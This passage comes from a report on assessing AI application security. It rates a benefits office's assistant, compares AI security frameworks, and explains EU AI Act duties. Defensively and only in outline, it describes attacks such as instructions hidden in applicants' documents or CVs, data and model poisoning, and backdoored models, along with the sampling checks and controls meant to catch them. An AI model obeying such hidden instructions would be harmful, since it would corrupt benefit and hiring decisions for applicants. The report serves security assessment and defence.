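| The assistant pays only if the stated income matches data from the tax authority | Hidden text in an applicant's documents | Depends on how many cases don't match |
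| Two lawyers approve every change to the rules | Tampering with the rules | A few minutes |
| A program fills in fixed letter templates from the open file only | Other people's data in a letter | None after installation |
| A clerk decides three random cases a day without seeing the assistant's result | Faults that affect many decisions | 3 hours |

The size of the random sample matters. In Britain, where the summarising tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by a campaign group that wants the tools suspended. In the city, 0.3 per cent of a month's 4,000 decisions would be 12. If a fault affected one decision in 20, the chance that a random sample of 12 missed it completely would be

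0.95¹² ≈ 54 per cent.

With three cases a day, or 60 a month, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Neither sample is likely to find one manipulated document.

A program could also check every letter against the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) develops this idea for food assistance in California, where the letter is often the only public explanation of a decision. Such a program could catch a letter that applied the wrong income limit, but it would miss one that applied the rules correctly to a false income figure.

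With these controls, the office needs about five clerks plus staff for the cases that don't match. If it keeps only those five clerks and the assistant fails, they can make 35 decisions a day by hand, leaving 165 applicants waiting after the first day instead of 60. The protection need for availability is then high, and the office needs a second hosting company or a reserve of trained staff.

The shortage also weakens the simplest safeguard, which is switching the assistant off. Germany's federal guidelines, BMDS's *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, set the ability to switch a system off at any time as the minimum form of human oversight and call for more as the risk rises. With five clerks left, switching off the assistant would stop most payments, so a manager who suspected tampering might hesitate to do it.

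### Two ratings open to dispute

"Very high" is the better rating for confidentiality as long as the assistant can read the files of the 300 refugees. These files name relatives abroad, whom a hostile government could arrest, and such a danger to personal freedom counts as very high in BSI's table. An assessor could argue for "high" because BSI asks for realistic scenarios and no foreign government is likely to search a municipal benefits office. But the rating leaves out likelihood, and an arrest would follow from the leak without any further accident.

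The higher rating would pass to the model service, the file index, the logs and the clerks' accounts. If no clerk were involved, it would also raise the assistant's integrity rating to very high, because the assistant could send the files to an outsider. The office might then have to give up the hosted model and buy its own computers.

Keeping the 300 files out of the assistant and restricting them to two clerks would take far less work. They make up 0.75 per cent of all files, so at the average rate they lead to one or two decisions a day. Handling these by hand takes an extra 20 minutes each, or about half an hour a day. With the files excluded, the assistant's rating legitimately returns to high.

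**Is the need for integrity normal or high when a clerk approves each decision?** One argument for "high" is that the clerk's approval is itself a control, so counting it when rating the damage comes close to circular reasoning, as with the locked door at the power plant. Another is that a single wrong refusal can leave a family without money for rent, which is serious for them even if the office corrects it a month later.

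The Home Office tool gives further grounds for doubt. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary before use and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. A sample of decisions showed no effect on quality, but the caseworkers had never seen the faulty summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the ministry checked later failed, or about 22 per cent. The ministry hasn't published its marking form, so it is unclear how serious these failures were.

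The case for "normal" is that BSI's own example also relies on staff to find errors, and that large-scale tampering would probably be noticed within a day. The office can test whether its clerks do find errors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends monitoring how often each official overrules the AI, since an official who never does so is probably not reviewing anything. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, a clerk who sees 200 a month should overrule about ten. The office can also add deliberately wrong drafts to the clerks' work and count how many they catch. Until it has tested this, "high" is the safer rating.

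Confidentiality already requires the threat analysis, so the higher rating would mainly add checks. If a second clerk spent 20 minutes on each refusal and another decided three random cases a day from scratch, these checks would take about 20 hours a day, almost a third of the time the assistant saves.

It would also change how removing the clerk appears in the assessment. The integrity rating would be high before and after, although false payments could now go out without anyone seeing them. To notice the difference, the office would have to repeat the threat analysis as well as the damage rating.

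## What the main frameworks share and where they differ

The benefits office based its assessment on its own files, clerks and payment limits. An auditor or council member may still ask whether the assessment follows a recognised framework for AI security. There are about ten such frameworks, and they agree on most of the work. They disagree on whether an organisation should rate the possible damage before it chooses controls, and hardly any offer a scale for rating it.

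### What each framework asks for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, is the broadest of the main frameworks. Organisations that use it assign responsibility for AI, describe each system and the people it affects, measure the risks and deal with the most important ones. Security is only one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include safety, fairness and privacy. NIST was revising the framework in December 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

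The Cyber AI Profile covers only cybersecurity. It starts from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that any organisation should aim for, such as stating how much risk it accepts. Megas and colleagues add notes on AI to these outcomes in three columns: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first column matters for assessing an application. The text is a preliminary draft, and NIST planned a fuller one for 2026.

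Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF, 2023) also addresses the whole organisation. Its six elements begin with extending existing security to AI and end with considering each system's risks in its business context. Google later added a map of risks and controls, which distinguishes companies that create models from those that only use them. In October 2025, it extended the framework to agents.

ENISA's multilayer framework (2023) sorts good practice into three layers: security measures for ordinary computers and networks, measures specific to AI, and measures specific to a sector such as health or energy. A hospital would need all three. ENISA wrote the framework partly for national supervisory authorities.

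The European standard developed from earlier British and international guidance. In November 2023 the cybersecurity agencies of Britain and the United States, with partners from 16 other countries, issued joint guidelines on secure AI development, which mainly advise providers on design, development, deployment and operation. Britain's government turned similar advice into a voluntary code of practice in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a full European standard in December. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British trade association techUK, names both the guidelines and the code as the standard's foundations.

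The standard, EN 304 223, is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and most of them state who is mainly responsible. A *developer* creates or adapts a model or system, a *system operator* puts it to use and maintains it, and a *data custodian* controls the data and the permissions to use them. The insurer in the earlier examples is a developer as well as an operator because it trained its model further. The benefits office, which rents its model, is mainly an operator, but could also count as a developer if it adapts the system.

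On 14 October 2026 the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to AI-specific security threats for organisations of every size. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, according to IsecT's independent guide, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026). Each threat gets about a page on how the attack works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and counter it. An older technical report, ISO/IEC TR 27563 (2023), shows how to assess security and privacy in particular uses of AI.

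The OWASP AI Exchange is a free website that lists threats to AI and the controls against each. Its contributors keep changing it, so an assessor should record the date of the version used. The AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, is meant more for checking suppliers. The first version, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with a questionnaire for suppliers.

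### The frameworks side by side

In the table, "rating" means a rating of the damage that an application could cause, which is the protection need.

| Framework | What is assessed | Goals named | Rating and scale | Controls | Evidence | Written for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | The organisation and each AI system | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | None; the organisation sets its own risk tolerance | Outcomes, not graded | The organisation's own measurements and records | Anyone who builds or uses AI |
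| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | The organisation's security programme | 106 security outcomes | None for applications; the draft ranks outcomes from 1 to 3 | References to NIST's control catalogue | None prescribed | Any organisation that uses or builds AI, or faces attackers who use it |
| SAIF | The organisation and its AI systems | Security, with some privacy | None | Listed by risk, not graded | None prescribed | Companies that create or use models |
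| ENISA's framework | Computers, AI system and sector | The three usual security goals, plus trustworthiness | None | Good practices in three layers | None prescribed | National authorities and AI companies |
| Joint guidelines | The AI system through its life | The three usual goals, in plain words | None | Recommended practices, not graded | None prescribed | Mainly providers of AI systems |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | The AI system and the organisations behind it | Security, with no fixed list of goals | None; controls follow the operator's risk tolerance | 72 provisions in the European standard, either "shall" or "should" | Documents, logs and test results; a separate text covers conformity | Developers, operators and data custodians |
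| ISO/IEC 27090 | The AI system through its life | Protection from deliberate attack | None; it describes possible consequences | Countermeasures for each threat | None prescribed | Organisations that develop or use AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 27563 | One use of AI | Security and privacy | An overall assessment of each use | Examples for each use | Discussed as "assurance" | Assessors and designers |
| OWASP AI Exchange | The application, the model and the development process | The three usual goals | No fixed scale | Listed by threat, not graded | Advice on testing | Developers and security specialists |
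| CSA AI Controls Matrix | The supplier and its AI service | Security and trustworthiness | None | 243 objectives, sorted by who is responsible | A completed questionnaire | Cloud and AI suppliers and their customers |

The Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) ranks outcomes by how soon an organisation should work on them, whatever the application. It rates understanding legal duties "3", the least urgent level, when the aim is to secure AI, but "1" when the aim is to use AI for defence. An assessor could easily misread "1" as a high protection need, which would confuse the urgency of a task with the damage from a failure.

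The frameworks also use the same words differently. ETSI defines risk assessment as "identifying, analysing and mitigating potential threats", while BSI's method treats mitigation as a later step. A supplier and a customer can therefore both say that the risk assessment is complete when only one of them means that threats have been mitigated. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, lists a common terminology among its priorities.

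### The common core

All ten frameworks start, explicitly or implicitly, from ordinary IT security. Megas and colleagues assume that an organisation already has a security programme. ISO describes established security practices as still essential, and ENISA's first layer consists entirely of them. For the benefits office, this means two-step login and timely software updates come before any defences against hidden instructions.

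The Cyber AI Profile uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever Megas and colleagues found nothing specific to AI to add. For example, encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting any other stored file. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session in April, reports objections that the phrase is ambiguous and can hide what AI changes. NIST proposed to write instead that it had identified no considerations specific to AI. The new wording is more accurate, but a hurried reader could think it means no action is needed and leave the weights unencrypted.

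An inventory makes such an oversight less likely. ETSI requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep a full list of their assets and the dependencies between them. The dependencies matter as much as the list because an asset's rating passes to the assets it depends on, for example from the benefits office's assistant to its file index.

The frameworks also follow an application through its life, but they divide it differently. The joint guidelines have four phases, and the European standard adds a fifth for end of life. ETSI requires a developer or operator that takes a model or system out of use to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and settings. This step is easy to forget. When the benefits office changes its hosting company, the old search index stays on the old host's computers until somebody deletes it, and much of it can be turned back into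 medical reports.

ETSI covers suppliers in some detail. Developers have to publish cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file, so that customers can check that nobody swapped the model in transit. An operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the documentation with its users. It must also repeat the evaluations of any released model before using it. A hash proves that the customer received the file the developer sent, but not that the file was free of backdoors, so the operator needs both the hash check and the evaluations.

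Most of the frameworks also include monitoring, but often in a weaker form. The European standard requires an operator to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends ("should") analysing those logs for anomalies or attacks. An operator can therefore comply without anyone reading the logs, and the thief who copies 40 files a day from the benefits office would continue until someone happened to look.

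### How much the texts overlap

The European standard makes it possible to put numbers on the family resemblance, because ETSI lists related publications under most of its principles. Eleven of the 13 principles have such a list. Counting the principles that cite each framework gives this result:

| Framework | Principles that cite it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | 10 |
| Joint guidelines of 2023 | 7 |
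| ENISA's multilayer framework | 4 |
| SAIF | 3 |
| AI RMF 1.0 | 1 |

The CSA matrix and ISO/IEC 27090 do not appear, and the ISO standard came out ten months later. The low figure for the AI RMF fits its broader purpose, since most of the framework is not about security.

These figures measure what the drafters chose to cite, not how many requirements overlap. The lists are incomplete, as ETSI says. For example, the joint guidelines give advice on monitoring and updates, but the lists under those two principles don't cite the guidelines. A single citation can also refer to a whole chapter or to one sentence.

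The Cyber AI Profile's references have the opposite weakness, as they can be too general to help an administrator much with a specific outcome. In the column on securing AI, the first eight outcomes all refer to the OWASP AI Exchange's chapter on general governance, although they range from understanding the organisation's mission to knowing which services it depends on.

A useful mapping between frameworks would show whether meeting a requirement in one also meets a requirement in the other, and whether the reverse is true. A developer that publishes hashes under the European standard has also partly achieved NIST's outcomes on suppliers, but an organisation can achieve those outcomes without publishing hashes. An organisation that wants to reuse its work for a second framework therefore has to check whether its existing evidence satisfies each new requirement. A table that only lists the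 two frameworks' requirements side by side will make the remaining work look smaller than it is.

### The same minimum for everyone, or a rating first

ETSI sets one minimum for all AI systems in scope. Of the standard's 72 provisions, 49 contain a binding "shall" and 23 only a "should", and this doesn't change between a canteen chatbot and a claims assistant. Every provision on suppliers is binding, but four of the five on human responsibility are recommendations. The use of independent testers is also only recommended, even for applications that could cause a death.

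The best argument for a uniform minimum is that ratings are unreliable. Two assessors may disagree, and a department that wants to avoid work has a reason to rate its application low. A developer that sells a model to thousands of customers doesn't know what each will use it for, so it cannot rate the potential damage. A buyer also learns more from knowing that a product meets a common standard than from knowing that it meets the needs its maker assigned to it. Gekker and colleagues report a need for technical standards with measurable baselines. Some of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments, and they disclose that it could profit from such recommendations.

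A fixed set of minimum requirements also covers measures that a threat analysis misses. The benefits office examined a hidden instruction, a stolen account and the theft of stored requests. Those cases would not have led it to publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, to test a recovery plan or to tell its clerks before the model changes, but the European standard requires all three measures.

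The best argument for rating protection needs first is that no single minimum can suit both low-risk and high-risk applications. A minimum that the canteen chatbot can meet at reasonable cost is too weak for a file that names a refugee's relatives. Taking the 300 refugee files out of the assistant was the cheapest and most effective step in the office's assessment, and the European standard would not have led the office to do it. Bank supervisors face the same range of risk within one industry, from customer service to credit decisions, so the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gives its examiners a framework with a step for classifying risk and an illustrative method for sorting AI systems and agents into tiers.

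ETSI also relies on such judgements. It has operators consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls, and asks for "proportionate" protection of confidential training data and weights. Neither term means much until someone has rated how much damage a leak would do. Without that rating, an operator that considers its risk tolerance high can comply by doing very little.

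NIST is moving towards a third position, in which the framework neither sets a minimum nor ranks anything. After more than 1,400 comments on the Cyber AI Profile, NIST put four options to a working session: keep the three priority levels, add a fourth, replace them with a measure of how far AI changes each outcome, or drop them. It preferred to drop them because priorities differ between organisations such as a hospital and a shop, and because the levels could conflict with those in its other profiles and would soon be out of date. A finance department could also use a lowest-level ranking to refuse a security manager's request for money.

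These are good reasons for a publisher not to rank outcomes for every organisation. An organisation can still rate them for itself, because its rating takes account of its sector and use and can change when they do. If NIST drops its priorities, organisations will need their own ratings more, since the profile will contain no other guidance on where to begin. One comment instead called for agreed minimum standards on matters such as agent permissions and recovery tests.

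A rough calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Take the company with 40 AI applications from the previous sections, in which a share h = 1/8 has high protection needs. All applications get the minimum. A thorough analysis adds E = 30 working days for each application that receives one, and a rating takes r = 1 day. Assessors overlook a share m of the high needs. L is the expected loss that a thorough analysis would prevent in an application with high needs, with likelihood included and expressed in working days. The average cost per application, beyond the minimum, is then

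- minimum only: hL,
- thorough analysis for all: E,
- rating first: r + h(1 − m)E + hmL.

If assessors overlook 10 per cent of the high needs, rating first is the cheapest choice for any loss L between about 39 and 2,050 working days, or roughly €31,000 to €1.6 million at €800 a day. Below that range the minimum is enough, and above it the company should analyse everything thoroughly. If assessors overlook 40 per cent, the upper limit falls to about €430,000.

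The case for rating first therefore depends on how accurate the ratings are, as supporters of a uniform minimum rightly argue. But even with poor assessors, rating first is justified across a wide range of conditions, and most organisations will fall within it. They should apply the minimum to every application and use the rating to decide what to add. The calculation ignores harm that can't be given a monetary value, so an application that could endanger a life needs the thorough analysis whatever the result.

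### Security alone, or trustworthiness as a whole

The AI RMF and the Fraunhofer catalogue cover security together with fairness, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. The European standard, the joint guidelines and ISO/IEC 27090 cover only security. An assessment based on these three would miss the problem if a claims assistant offered lower payments to people who write poor German, because nobody has attacked the system.

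In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) at the software company Red Hat argue for managing security and safety separately. By safety they mean preventing an AI system from harming people in normal operation, including through bias. Security needs staff who know about encryption, networks and access rights, while questions of bias and offensive output call for ethicists, policymakers and the public. The problems also develop differently. A software flaw exists from the day somebody writes the code, and the owner can fix it, whereas an acceptable answer may become offensive as society changes, even if the model stays the same. They therefore recommend separate but parallel structures under one risk management function.

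The argument for a single assessment is that one event often belongs to both fields, as when a prompt injection leads to a toxic answer. Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede this and warn that an organisation that manages the two fields in isolation will miss risks. They consider the AI RMF a good start but find that it lacks detail on how to connect the two fields.

The goals can also conflict. ETSI requires operators to log user activity so that they can investigate incidents. The company with the translation tool wants to delete all text within 24 hours, because a year of contracts in the log would attract thieves. Its security and data protection teams need to agree on what to log, perhaps recording who used the tool and when but not what they translated.

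Most organisations seem better off with separate assessments followed by a joint decision. The person who rates confidentiality doesn't have to be an expert on fairness, but somebody has to see both results before the application goes live, and the security frameworks rarely ensure this.

They also tend to look at damage from the owner's side. IsecT criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for covering threats that worry the owner of an AI system but not those that worry its users or third parties, and for largely leaving out accidents and attacks by insiders. An insurer that relied on the standard alone could overlook the claims officer who is friends with a violent man, and might treat a leaked address mainly as damage to its own reputation.

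The European standard does have a term for outsiders, "affected entities", but defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. That would exclude an applicant whom the benefits office refuses because of a manipulated draft. For affected entities, the standard recommends only that developers and operators support them during and after an incident. The assessor still needs a row for damage to outsiders in the rating table.

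### Outcomes or prescribed measures

A framework can describe the results an organisation should achieve or the steps to get there. The Cyber AI Profile describes results, for example that the organisation has established, communicated and maintained a statement of how much risk it accepts. A bank might need a 50-page policy to achieve this, while half a page might be enough for a bakery.

The argument for requiring outcomes is that such requirements stay valid for longer and suit organisations of every size. The best defence against hidden instructions will probably change several times in the coming years, so a standard that prescribed today's defence would soon force organisations to buy something obsolete. Requiring outcomes also lets organisations choose a cheaper solution that the drafters did not think of, such as removing the assistant's mail account instead of filtering its messages.

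Prescribed measures are easier to check than required outcomes, and the European standard from ETSI contains both. A tester can establish within minutes whether a developer has published hashes for its model files. The standard also requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which no tester can confirm because an attacker may find a new attack tomorrow. An auditor has no way to choose between a strict reading of this provision, which nobody meets, and a generous one, which anyone who has run a few tests meets.

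Prescribed measures help small organisations most. A town with two IT employees can follow an instruction to record the address and date of every web page in its training data. It would struggle if it were only told to know where its data come from, because it would first have to decide what information meets that requirement.

An organisation can carry out a prescribed measure without any benefit. For example, the standard requires staff training to include AI security content tailored to people's roles, and an organisation could comply by giving clerks a video that they ignore. If the standard prescribed an outcome instead, the organisation would at least have reason to ask whether the clerks can now recognise a manipulated document.

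An organisation can combine the two by writing the outcome as its security goal and the measure as its requirement, as the insurer did. If the measure becomes obsolete, the goal still defines what its replacement has to achieve. This is harder for a publisher because it doesn't know the application. That is why EN 304 223 has a guide with examples and a separate specification for assessing conformity, and why NIST is writing control overlays to go with its profile.

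### Which framework for which task

The large number of frameworks is a burden. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a single, curated collection of guidance and tools as the most cost-effective improvement in AI security. Until there is a collection that everybody uses, an organisation can choose frameworks according to the task.

| Task | Most useful text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
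| Rating the damage | BSI's table or FIPS 199 | They have scales with written criteria for each level |
| Explaining to management who is responsible for AI | AI RMF | It covers all risks and needs little technical knowledge |
| Adding AI to an existing security programme | Cyber AI Profile | It follows the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many programmes already use |
| Listing threats and possible controls | OWASP AI Exchange | It is free, detailed and frequently updated |
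| Listing threats when a contract calls for an ISO standard | ISO/IEC 27090 | It covers similar ground with international recognition |
| Advising a small team that is about to build something | Joint guidelines of 2023 | They are short and follow the order of the work |
| Setting a minimum for a supplier in Europe | EN 304 223 | It assigns duties to each party, and most provisions are binding on anyone who claims to comply |
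| Comparing cloud suppliers | CSA AI Controls Matrix | Every supplier answers the same questionnaire |
| Writing rules for a whole sector | ENISA's framework | It separates sector rules from general ones |
| Finding out which risks fall to the user of a model | SAIF | Its map separates them from the creator's |

Few organisations need more than three of these. The benefits office could keep BSI's table for the ratings and search the OWASP AI Exchange for threats beyond the three it has analysed. It could then write the European standard into its contract with the hosting company and should make the most important recommendations mandatory there. The obvious candidates are independent security tests and log analysis, which the hosting company could otherwise omit while still complying with the standard.

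## Legal risk classes and what the law requires

Unlike most of the frameworks compared so far, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are, but a "high-risk" classification does not establish a system's protection need, and the two can differ widely. The legal class depends on what the system is for and how it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The protection need also depends on the organisation's own losses, and the assessor sets it separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

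### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act bans a few practices. A 2026 amendment extends the ban, effective 2 December 2026, to systems made to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and transparency requirements for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

A system can become high-risk in two ways, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. It can fall under product safety law, for example if the AI is a safety component of a medical device that an outside body has to assess, or its use can be listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, according to *Annex III*, a summary by the software consultancy INNOQ. The benefits office's assistant is therefore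 probably high-risk.

A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons before selling the system. The European Commission rejects this argument for a system that recommends jobseekers to employers, because the recommendations directly affect who gets referred. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, cover other borderline cases.

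### Three systems with both ratings

Suppose a coffee wholesaler with revenue of €200 million lets a model trade coffee futures, which are contracts to buy or sell coffee later at a price fixed now. An attacker who feeds the model false prices could make it lose €15 million in an afternoon, which could ruin the company. Under the limits used earlier, a loss of €10 million or more rates very high, so the model has a very high need for integrity. The AI Act still places no high-risk duties on the model, because Annex III doesn't list commodity trading and the loss falls on the company.

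The same company uses a tool that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies automated ranking as high-risk because such systems may perpetuate discrimination. The tool's need for availability is normal, because a one-day failure would only delay recruiters' reading of the applications by a day and harm nobody. Its need for confidentiality is higher because an applicant could lose her present job if her application leaked. Its need for integrity is also higher because a hidden instruction in one CV could push a better candidate off the shortlist.

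The insurer's claims assistant appears to fall outside Annex III because it only helps to process claims, while the annex covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Yet a leak from the assistant could get a woman in hiding killed.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading model | No | High: rivals could exploit its strategy | Very high | Normal: staff can trade by phone |
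| Recruitment tool | Yes | High | High | Normal |
| Claims assistant | Apparently not | Very high | High | Normal |

It is better to use the legal class as a reason to look closely at a system's protection needs than to derive the ratings from it. Lawmakers listed the high-risk uses because failures can hurt people, so an assessor who rates such a system "normal" for all three security goals should write down why. Automatically rating every high-risk system "high" for every goal would be simple, but the company would pay for a standby server that the recruitment tool does not need, and the trading model would get no extra protection.

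The class can also affect the rating through fines. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine F for a company with worldwide annual revenue R is

F = max(€15 million, 0.03 R).

For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, and a 2026 amendment extends this to "small mid-caps", the next size up. With revenue of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million under the general rule and €6 million under the rule for smaller firms. On the wholesaler's scale, €15 million would rate very high and €6 million high. The assessor should use a realistic fine instead of the maximum, and include it only in scenarios where the company has neglected a duty, which a successful attack alone does not prove.

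### What Articles 9 and 15 demand

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider identifies known and foreseeable risks, evaluates those that arise from intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns after the sale, and takes measures to address the risks. It should first remove or reduce risks through design, then add safeguards against those it can't eliminate, and finally inform users and, where appropriate, train them.

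Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The maker of the recruitment tool could therefore leave the theft of its own model out of its analysis. The residual risk has to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but the article doesn't specify who decides whether it is. A protection needs assessment is stricter on this point, because a named person has to accept the residual risk.

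Testing must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. For the recruitment tool, one threshold might be that hidden text changes the ranking in no more than 5 of 1,000 manipulated CVs. Both the law and the Fraunhofer catalogue let the provider choose the number.

Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must address five things, illustrated here with the recruitment tool:

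- *Data poisoning.* Someone adds false hiring records to the training data, and the tool learns to prefer graduates of one college.
- *Model poisoning.* The provider builds on a ready-made language model into which an attacker has put a backdoor.
- *Adversarial examples, or model evasion.* An applicant words a CV so that the model makes a mistake.
- *Confidentiality attacks.* A user gets the tool to reveal details of earlier applicants.
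- *Model flaws.* These are weaknesses in the model itself, and an attacker may exploit them.

The article doesn't name prompt injection, but its general wording covers an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, because the applicant alters the output without authority. It is less clear whether "third parties" includes a dishonest employee. Overload attacks aren't listed either, but they arguably fall under the same general wording because they reduce a system's performance.

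Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act requires organisational measures, such as having a recruiter recheck a sample of rankings. Article 15 calls for "technical and organisational measures" against errors and faults, but its paragraph on cybersecurity mentions only technical solutions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Pötsch (2024) reports in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* that an earlier version of this paper concluded the Act leaves open whether organisational measures are mandatory, while researchers at the Commission think both kinds are necessary. A provider would be unwise to rely on technical measures alone, because they often can't reduce the risk enough.

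### Who has to do what

The Act places most duties on the *provider*, which develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its work.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Runs the Article 9 process | Reports risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities |
| Cybersecurity | Builds the system to meet Article 15 | Follows the instructions for use |
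| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent, trained people with the authority to intervene |
| Records | Writes the technical documentation | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Proof | Has a quality management system and completes a conformity assessment before sale | Monitors the system; a public authority also makes sure that it is registered |

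The description of the provider's duties of proof in this section follows the summary in the European Commission's consultation paper, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*. The description of the deployer's duties is based mainly on the official summary of the Commission's *Article 26*.

Article 15 therefore affects the deployer mainly through the instructions. If these allow the recruitment tool to read only one mailbox, a deployer that connects it to all mailboxes breaks the law and weakens its own security. The deployer still needs its own assessment, because the provider doesn't know what else is in that mailbox. *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, also shows that other legal duties still apply. The six months of logs are another asset to rate, since they may contain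 applicants' personal data.

A deployer can become a provider without writing any software. A company that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The original maker then has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its product into a high-risk system. For a chatbot with no fixed use, a rule such as "Do not use this to judge applicants" therefore has legal as well as practical value.

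### The dates now in force

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them:

- to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III,
- to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

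Lawmakers gave two main reasons. The technical standards providers were meant to follow were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them.

Providers get more time for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. This deadline applies to the benefits office's assistant.

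As a side effect, the exemption gives providers a reason to leave a weak defence as it is, because redesigning it might count as a significant change and make the whole set of duties apply. Buyers can counter this by writing security requirements into their contracts now. The postponement is no reason to put off the protection needs assessment, since an applicant can already hide an instruction in a CV.

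### The Commission's guiding principles

In 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, the Commission's Joint Research Centre analysed what the cybersecurity requirement would mean in practice. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) sets out these principles:

1. The requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its parts, such as the model.
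2. Compliance calls for a security risk assessment that takes the system's design into account and leads to the necessary measures.
3. The work is continuous and combines proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI.
4. Methods for securing AI models have limits. A system can still comply if measures elsewhere reduce the risk enough, but this may not always be possible.

The first and last principles help a provider whose model can't reliably resist manipulated text. The recruitment tool's maker could use an ordinary program to remove invisible text from each CV before the model receives it. The model would be no better at resisting manipulation, but applicants could no longer hide instructions in white letters. They could still write instructions in visible text and hope that no recruiter reads them, so the risk assessment must also address that remaining risk.

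Because of the fourth principle, the researchers also expected that some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technology might be unable to comply at all. A provider may not lawfully sell such a system for a high-risk use. An agent that reads strangers' documents and decides on benefits without a clerk could be one of these systems, unless its designers restrict what it can do.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

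"Appropriate" cybersecurity is hard to test, so the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to define it more precisely. CEN's draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), covers organisational and technical solutions for high-risk systems over their whole life, and providers of other systems can use it too. It addresses only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves out ordinary IT security, which still applies. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also take the underlying computers and networks into account. Providers who follow the standard will therefore still need a conventional security assessment.

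The draft starts with the circumstances of use and the assets, then covers vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then measures, tests and documentation. It has 25 separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, five for each of the five items in Article 15. "Control" here means only measures that limit the consequences. Threats to generative AI have one short clause. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act doesn't mention.

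CEN uses two definitions of risk. The first comes from the AI Act and combines the probability of harm with its severity. The second, "cybersecurity risk", comes from another EU law and concerns "loss or disruption" caused by an incident. A note to this second definition refers to harm to an organisation. The wholesaler's €15 million is a risk in the second sense, but Article 9 does not cover it. An assessor who follows the draft should record which kind of risk each entry is. Otherwise, the assessment may focus on the company's losses and neglect the harm to applicants.

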